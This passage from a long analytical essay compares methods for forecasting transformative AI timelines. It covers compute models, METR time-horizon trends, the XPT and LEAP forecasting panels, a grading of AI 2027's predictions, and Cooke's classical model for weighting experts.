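As in August, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rows rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or its employees overestimate how much AI helps, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason. Most of the simple methods also ignore any further acceleration from automation, which pushes their dates too late. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration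 compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not determine why the August model had been so far off, and call their analysis of the question highly preliminary. This matters because filtering only selects among simulations that the model already produces. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match November's acceleration for the wrong reasons and give poor forecasts for 2027.

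Filtering to match 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as known. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if AI's true contribution were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Starting from the August model's 4%, Bayes' rule gives only a 25% chance that the true contribution is at least 1.7x.

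That result depends heavily on how much a forecaster trusted the model in August. Someone who gave it a weight of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 to a view in which a 1.7x acceleration had a 30% chance, would have raised their probability of that acceleration from 9% to 45%.

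## Which has been more accurate so far, trends or experts?

More accurate sources should usually get more weight, but no forecast of TAI has resolved yet, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. For now, researchers can only check forecasts of related things, such as computing prices, training costs, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters of every kind expected too little progress in these areas. Forecasts that followed recent trends closely have generally done better than expert panels, although choosing the right trend has taken a good deal of judgement.

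### Inputs to the compute models

Cotra's 2020 model is fairly easy to check because it has a separate growth rate for each input. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared these rates with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025:

| Growth per year | Cotra | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

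Cotra's figure for training compute is her total divided by her efficiency rate. She came close on spending and the price of compute, but did not account for companies lengthening their training runs. Efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of her total error, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. Her main evidence was the trend for image classifiers, whose efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI because she expected it to be a harder target. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on harder tasks, where more of the good ideas are still undiscovered. Using the classifier trend unchanged would have removed only about 30% of the efficiency error, so most of the error came from choosing that trend rather than from her adjustment to it.

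Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds AI's help with AI research, had a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, it gives 2030.

The XPT's superforecasters predicted training spending less accurately than Cotra, even though they made their forecasts two years later. Even if the cost of the largest training run had only doubled each year after GPT-4's $50 million in 2022, it would have reached about $250 million by the end of 2024, seven times the $35 million they forecast. By the end of 2025 it would have reached $500 million, half of Cotra's $1 billion forecast for that year.

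The superforecasters also did worse on the price of compute than Cotra, who had revised her forecast in 2022. Hadshar compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's 2023 estimate and found that a dollar already bought more operations than either had expected it to buy a year or two later. The superforecasters were closer on efficiency, at about 1.5-fold a year for image classifiers.

This doesn't clearly show that trends have been more accurate than experts, since everyone involved mixed data with judgement. Cotra's better forecast of spending probably came from her reasoning about what companies would be willing to pay rather than from a trend.

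### What the tournament's participants got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
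| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did clearly better here, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

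One reason may be that experts tended to expect more from technology in general. Participants overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts on those questions were further off. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. These experts were not the ones who specialised in AI, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that experts may be optimistic about their field whether or not it is about to advance quickly, and that AI experts happened to be in a field that did.

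Simple rules beat most of the participants. On average, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This is the most direct comparison of trends with experts so far, and trends come out slightly ahead. The no-change rule would have missed the Olympiad gold medal, but the institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes simple rules look good.

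The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Those forecasts were about risk rather than the date of TAI, so more accurate participants might still have had different views on timelines. But the result doesn't support trusting someone's view of 2070 more because they forecast benchmarks well.

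### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when a leader promised something in six months, anyone who expected it to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

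Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. His own forecasts there were more bullish than most, which makes them a useful upper guide to what the panel expected:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
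| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high, although it covers frontier AI in general.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

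Todd blames two mistakes for most of his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. On a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has risen by only two points may soon rise by ten.

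His ranking of company leaders depends on how strictly deadlines are applied. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists five well-known predictions that could be graded by August, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably less accurate than average. Even so, anyone including leaders' dates in a weighted forecast should clearly move them later first.

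Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This is arguably the most relevant prediction anyone has scored, because TAI is defined by its effects on society. But nearly everyone agreed on it, so it is no help in deciding whom to trust.

### The 2026 time horizon

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that experts had expected over eight months had already happened.

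Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the average for 2019–2025. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given 6.4 hours, and Todd had forecast 6. The experts' answer therefore also looks much like a trend extrapolation, but of the older, slower trend.

METR published its latest measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is probably for 50% success, so it isn't comparable with the panel's. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it was about 11 hours by the November update, three times the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. This could be too high, since Mythos Preview was an unusually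 large jump and Todd, writing in October, thought 6 hours by the end of the year still seemed on track, though that is also well above the experts' forecast.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median date was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. If the horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts must have either expected a sharp slowdown or answered the two questions without comparing them. On both questions, and on the date of AGI, superforecasters now expected slightly faster progress than experts did. Giving superforecasters less weight because the XPT showed them to be too cautious about AI would therefore have corrected for a difference that no longer existed.

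People who study these trends professionally also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the horizon at 50% success. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she chose 24 to allow for faster recent growth, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for a model released less than three months earlier. Cotra then guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. A horizon of one work week in November is well above her first forecast but well below her second.

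The measurements are rough at this level. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Forecasts are therefore better scored on doubling times than on horizons, and the panel's implied doubling time of seven months was much too long.

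A constant doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that AI is improving at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because part of the earlier growth was easy, a slowdown should have been more likely afterward, but growth didn't slow.

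### A scenario that ran fast

*AI 2027* is the main example of a trend-based forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, overall, measurable progress through the end of 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70–90%, citing the group's August update.

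Stretching the scenario's calendar converts a pace into dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range at the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

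Accuracy varied widely across individual predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, against $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a central run of the scenario's model, but 66% when measured against the published graph, which contained an error.

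The result also depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category first gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures. Their harsh self-grading counts in their favour, though outside graders would be better. *AI 2027* also described the course of events they considered most likely, with dates earlier than their median forecasts. Events running somewhat behind that scenario therefore don't by themselves show that their forecasts were wrong.

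The scenario still compares well with the LEAP experts' forecast. It predicted progress about a third faster than it has been, while the experts' seven-month doubling time implied about half the reported speed. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, with a weight of 0.7 on the scenario, would have given the right pace. That weight isn't suitable for actual forecasts because the two errors are on different measures, but it illustrates why combining forecasts with opposite biases can work better than picking the more accurate one.

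Forecasts of faster progress haven't always been more accurate, either. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, with a 50% time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. That didn't happen, as Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A year later, even the forecast from the AI Futures Project's August model was too slow to match the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic.

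### How much should this change the weights?

Taken at face value, the XPT's benchmark results would strongly favor experts over superforecasters. Experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did, and these ratios multiply to about 65. A forecaster who started with equal weights on the two groups and updated by Bayes' rule would raise the experts' weight from 0.5 to 0.98.

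That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, and they probably weren't. Language models improved much faster than people expected, which raised all four scores. If the four results are one surprise measured four times, the appropriate factor is closer to their geometric mean, 2.8, which raises the experts' weight to only 0.74. The items on Todd's list probably aren't independent either. FrontierMath, competitive programming and time horizons all benefited when companies began relying on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who didn't foresee that change would have been wrong about all three.

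If a panel consistently predicts progress too late, it also makes more sense to move its dates earlier than to lower its weight, but it is hard to know how far to move them. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply an overall median of about 2057 for agreement that AGI exists. If they had overestimated the remaining time by a factor of two, as they seem to have done with time horizons, the corrected date would be about 2042. But their doubts about AGI may have little to do with how fast benchmark scores rise. Someone can learn that AI is improving at coding twice as fast as they expected and still think it will take decades to do a manager's job.

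Some evidence supports that view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two named in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

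Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that time horizon trends are badly misleading. Using scores on the capabilities index, he estimates that the best 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September. The equivalent for real research work was about 12 minutes according to OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, and about 9 minutes according to Google's.

The size of this gap matters less than it seems to, because METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that horizons should differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is also a reconstruction in a range where measurements are unreliable, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff attempted may have been impossible. His claim about growth is more serious. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark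 trend from June to October. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but if the slower growth continues, forecasters who extrapolated benchmarks will have predicted benchmark results correctly but not when AI can do the work.

Compute models have the same weakness. Correcting the growth rates in Davidson's version gives 2030, which matches many current forecasts. This match doesn't confirm the compute requirement, because most of those forecasters have been looking at the same trends. A model can have every other input right and still be decades off if the requirement is wrong.

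Milestones closer to TAI would be better tests. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that automates more than half of AI research. The XPT has one such question due in 2030, on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, a forecaster who began with equal weights should raise the experts' weight to 0.9. If it doesn't, the superforecasters' weight should rise only to 0.52, because both groups thought it unlikely.

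## Does a small tested panel do better than a large survey?

A small panel can be nearly as accurate as a survey of thousands, because extra respondents don't remove mistakes that everyone shares. In some other fields, testing the panel's members on questions with known answers has improved the forecast further, but nobody has shown that it does so for transformative AI.

The term "calibration panel" can mean a small group whose answers become a model's inputs or weights, like the eight Epoch AI staff members who rated other people's timeline forecasts. It can also mean a group whose members answer test questions so that the better forecasters' answers get more weight. One panel can be both, but nobody tested the Epoch AI staff.

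### How much do extra respondents help?

Suppose each respondent's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two respondents' errors have a correlation of r. If n people answer, then

variance of the average = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

More respondents shrink the second term but not the first. If a typical individual's date is off by 40 years, the average is typically off by:

| Correlation between errors | 8 people | 2,778 people |
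|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.1 | 18.4 years | 12.7 years |
| 0.3 | 24.9 years | 21.9 years |
| 0.5 | 30.0 years | 28.3 years |

If forecasters' errors are independent, the small panel's error is about 19 times as large as the error of a survey the size of Grace and colleagues' in 2023, but it is only 14% larger if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, even an infinitely large survey is no more accurate than three or four people whose errors are independent.

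AI researchers can make the same mistakes because they read the same papers and see the same graphs. The questionnaire can also introduce errors that all respondents share. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date differed by 17 years depending on whether respondents filled in years or probabilities, and recruiting more people would not have shown which version was right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a question about the share of American work hours that generative AI assists. Respondents were shown a current figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a paper. The later version puts it at around 4%, so everyone on the panel started from a figure that was probably half the correct one.

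Panelists simulated by an AI system are an extreme case of correlated respondents. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) gave a language model many personas and asked each to forecast growth, inflation and unemployment. The middle half of the answers usually spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the spread among human forecasters. The average forecast was often about as accurate as the human average, but adding personas made almost no difference.

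The formula also assumes that the panel is a random sample of the people who would have answered the survey. Panels rarely are, because somebody picks the members, often from people they already know. Each choice also matters much more in a small group. Replacing someone who expects TAI in 2035 with someone who expects it in 2100 moves the average of eight people by eight years, but the average of 2,778 people by about nine days. A large survey has a selection problem too, since most people invited don't reply.

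### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The best-known method for testing a panel is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Its users include the World Health Organization and the volcano observatory on Montserrat. Each expert answers the questions under study, plus test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

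These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is a p-value that measures how compatible the results are with those percentages. With N test questions, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

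where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i and sᵢ is the actual share.

An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. On a scale with fixed ends, the score for one question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the fraction of the scale that interval i covers. The score for the whole test is the average over the questions.

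Suppose three experts answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and each gives the same percentiles every time:

| Expert | Percentiles given | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| B | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |
| C | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

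B is far too confident, because six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. The model gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, which is set to make the pooled forecast score best on the test questions. If the cutoff excludes only B, A and C are weighted in proportion to their products, which gives A 0.79 and C 0.21. If A, B and C put the chance of TAI by some date at 30%, 80% and 10%, equal weights would give 40% and the performance weights would give 26%.

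Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because calibration scores differ so much between experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. In the most widely used version, the information score also varies by question, so an expert who is unsure about a question and gives a wide range has less influence on the answer to it.

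### Do the weights work on new questions?

Researchers can rarely check a panel's forecasts, because panels are used when answers are hard to get. They mostly rely on the test questions instead. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the weights had been fitted to those answers.

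A better test used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pool. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The improvement came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence about TAI could therefore choose equal weights based on the same results.

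Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first questioned whether the weights would work on new questions, left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

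Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises that expert's weight in the pool used to predict its answer. They also found large discrepancies between some of Lin and Cheng's results and the original ones. Eggstaff and colleagues split the questions in many ways, producing 75 million predictions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

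The two sides may also be judging different things. Hanea and Nane (2021) write in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that equal weights often do well for a single best estimate, while performance weights describe uncertainty better. This would help explain why equal weights have been so hard to beat in other fields, where forecasters mostly compare single estimates. Overall, the evidence seems to favour performance weights modestly, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable review, which uses his own scoring rule.

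The 33 studies also suggest that averaging experts' dates is risky. This is the same operation as averaging their percentiles, which gave results so overconfident that a standard statistical test would reject their accuracy in 18 of the studies. The method's good results on economic forecasts may therefore not carry over to TAI.

### Small groups of good forecasters

The largest experiment in choosing good forecasters was the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament on world events sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Each year, the project called the most accurate 2% of its participants superforecasters and put them in teams with each other.

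Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed nearly 700,000 of the project's forecasts. One method weighted people by their past accuracy and by how often they updated, ignored the oldest forecasts, and moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. The least accurate forecaster's accuracy score was a tenth of the best forecaster's, so nobody was excluded for inaccuracy. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, this method would rate the one that happened as more likely 98.5% of the time. It beat several machine learning models, but Martin didn't compare it with a plain average, so the result doesn't show how much the weights helped.

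Martin also cites a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that ranks the signs of a good forecaster. Accuracy on earlier questions comes first, followed by closeness to the consensus, habits such as frequent updating, and traits such as intelligence. Expertise, measured by knowledge tests and the like, comes last. AI surveys mostly choose people for expertise, so a tested panel might do better even if its members know less about AI. Closeness to the consensus can be measured before any question resolves, but using it to choose a TAI panel would remove the people who might be right when the consensus is wrong.

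Good forecasters may also have more knowledge in common. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) estimates how much of the relevant information each participant in the Good Judgment Project had, on a scale from 0 to 1. Superforecasters averaged 0.80, compared with 0.47 for people working alone and 0.50 for ordinary teams. But under its model, we would also expect people on the same team to share more information.

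Suppose testing finds eight people who are typically off by 30 years instead of 40. If their errors still have a correlation of 0.3, the formula from earlier gives their average an error of 18.7 years, compared with 21.9 years for the 2,778-person survey. If teamwork or similar backgrounds raise the correlation to 0.5, the panel's error rises to 22.5 years and the survey is slightly better. Organisers who choose accurate people should therefore also try to find people who reason differently, and collect their forecasts before they talk to one another.

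Identifying which forecasters are slightly better takes a lot of questions. FutureSearch, which tracks how well AI systems forecast, compared nine of them on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. One was clearly best, but the next four were too close to rank. Cooke's method can work with about ten questions because experts' calibration differs so much, but ten are only enough to identify people who are wildly overconfident. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two answers out of ten, so the weights the method gives to the other experts are mostly noise.

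### Small panels on AI timelines

The clearest comparison of a small tested group with a large survey of AI researchers comes from early 2023. Eight members of the Samotsvety forecasting team gave a median of 2043, while the 738 researchers in the 2022 survey gave 2059. Epoch AI's staff gave the eight forecasters five times as much weight as the survey.

Part of the 16-year gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. Samotsvety forecast when AI would converse as well as a very capable person who can consult experts, and pass as human even to someone trying to expose it. The researchers forecast HLMI, which includes physical work. The survey also took place before ChatGPT came out, while Samotsvety answered afterward, in January 2023. In September 2022, Samotsvety had given much later dates.

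Chance may explain some of the rest. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the average of eight people picked at random from a survey would typically differ from the full survey's average by about 12 years. The method of pooling also matters. Hadshar lists Samotsvety's own aggregate as 81% by 2100, but Epoch AI's curves for the same forecasters give 89%.

In the next survey, in October 2023, researchers put HLMI at 2047, only four years after Samotsvety's date for an easier milestone. The small panel arguably anticipated where the survey would go, though it had seen ChatGPT before answering, and both groups could still be wrong.

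The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, provides a comparison within a single event. These are the median probabilities that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by each date that AGI exists:

| Group | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |

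The specialists' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 hardly differed from those of the other experts. The only large difference was for 2030, the forecast that will resolve first. If Bostrom does affirm AGI by 2030, the experts' weight against the superforecasters would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 using the specialists' answer, but only to 0.75 using the answer from all experts.

The median of five people's answers is one person's answer, so it can change a lot when different people take part. In the tournament, the five AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100. In the later survey, 23 specialists gave 5%. The superforecasters' answer hardly changed between the two, so the drop among specialists probably comes mainly from who answered.

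Groups of proven forecasters can also disagree. In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*. Six months earlier, LEAP's superforecasters had given a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, sounds easier to achieve than superhuman AI, so matching the definitions would probably widen the gap. Some of the gap may be because LEAP's date is for agreement that AGI exists, and because much evidence of faster progress appeared between the two forecasts. But a difference of almost two decades is hard to explain without a real disagreement about AI, which a good record on world events evidently doesn't settle.

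### How much depends on who answers?

If panellists give ranges as well as best guesses, analysts can separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement, meaning the differences between people's central forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

If disagreement between experts is 51% of the variance, one randomly chosen expert's central forecast will typically differ from the group's average by 0.71 of the overall standard deviation. The average of eight randomly chosen experts will typically differ by 0.25, and the average of 339, the size of LEAP's panel, by 0.04. Eight people are therefore enough to get a rough idea of what the experts think.

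Disagreement matters less on some questions than others. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report a similar breakdown for economists' forecasts of the American economy. Their figures imply the following typical differences from the group's average:

| Forecast | Share of variance from disagreement | One economist | Random panel of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
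| Growth in 2030 | 16% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Growth in 2050 | 20% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Labour force participation in 2030 | 12% | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 40% | 4.3 points | 1.5 points |

The median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 58% by 2050. A random panel of eight could easily have reported a fall of two or five points instead of four. The forecast for growth in 2030 would have varied little from one panel of eight to another.

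Very little of the economists' disagreement came from different views about how fast AI will improve. For growth in 2030, those differences accounted for 0.3% of the total variance, while disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounted for 16.1%. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because two people who both imagined "rapid" progress could have had different systems in mind. Still, TAI is defined by its effects on society, so a panel on it should include people who disagree about economics as well as AI. Recruiting from several professions doesn't guarantee this, since Karger and colleagues found that people differed more within groups than between them.

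None of these calculations would reveal an error that everyone shares. The survey showed historical data prominently, and its authors suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. If so, the economists would have agreed more and been less accurate, and the breakdown would have made a small panel look more reliable than it was.

### Can short-run tests justify long-run weights?

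Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane recommend test questions about future events in the same field, and call past events in a neighbouring field a last resort. In one of their examples, experts are tested on vaccination rates that are about to be published, then forecast the same rates for 2030. For TAI, the closest equivalents are next year's training costs, benchmark scores and use of AI at work. These are future events, but at best in a neighbouring field, since forecasting a benchmark doesn't require a view on whether AI will transform the economy.

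The time spans also differ greatly, since the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for 1 to 549 days ahead, while a TAI forecast may be for decades ahead. In the XPT, weighting people's long-run forecasts of catastrophes by their short-run accuracy would have changed the result very little, because those forecasts were almost uncorrelated with short-run accuracy.

Another problem is that many of LEAP's experts underestimated recent AI progress. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. AI solved one in 2026, so Bayes' rule would raise the first group's weight relative to the second by a factor of at least 2.7. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, a level it passed in 2026.

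Weighting people by these results would favour those who expected fast progress in mathematics. Some of them may be excellent forecasters, but others may expect fast progress in everything. A fair test also needs questions that optimists are likely to get wrong, such as how soon companies will adopt a technology or how much it will affect employment. Without such questions, the test mostly measures optimism, and weighting people by their scores will produce an early date for TAI.

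*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested a longer test in 2017. Its respondents expected AI to reach many specific milestones within ten years, so researchers could later check which individuals had been right. Ten years is much closer than 549 days to the time span of a TAI forecast. The test requires organisers to keep each person's answers for that long, and the people who did best may have changed their views about TAI by then.

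Skill at one kind of question also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who gave better ranges for individual quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on each other. Panellists who forecast training costs well may therefore be bad at choosing weights for rival timeline models. Testing them on training costs and then having them choose the weights would make the weights look better supported than they are.

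A reasonable compromise is to trust the test partly. In the example with three experts, equal weights gave 40% and performance weights gave 26%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that test performance carries over to TAI could take 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 26%, or about 36%. The 30% is a judgement, but stating it is better than assuming zero or one. For TAI, a chance closer to zero seems right for ranking competent forecasters, but there is a stronger case for giving less weight to someone who is badly overconfident.

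### What a small panel is good for

A small panel is probably most useful for supplying a model's inputs. Someone who has never thought about the cost of training runs can't give a good range for 2030 in a few minutes, and organisers of a survey of thousands can't expect respondents to spend much longer. A small group can study the data, see what its answers imply and explain its reasoning. Organisers can also test the panel directly on many of these inputs by asking for next year's costs and prices along with those for 2030. They can't do this for the amount of compute that TAI requires, so a panel that estimates it needs members with different theories of how AI will develop.

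If the panel also chooses weights for whole models, the organisers should publish the forecast that each member's weights produce. Among Epoch AI's staff, these forecasts ranged from 16% to 41%, which the average alone would not have shown. The panel could also estimate how likely TAI is if the compute model is wrong, a question the XPT left out.

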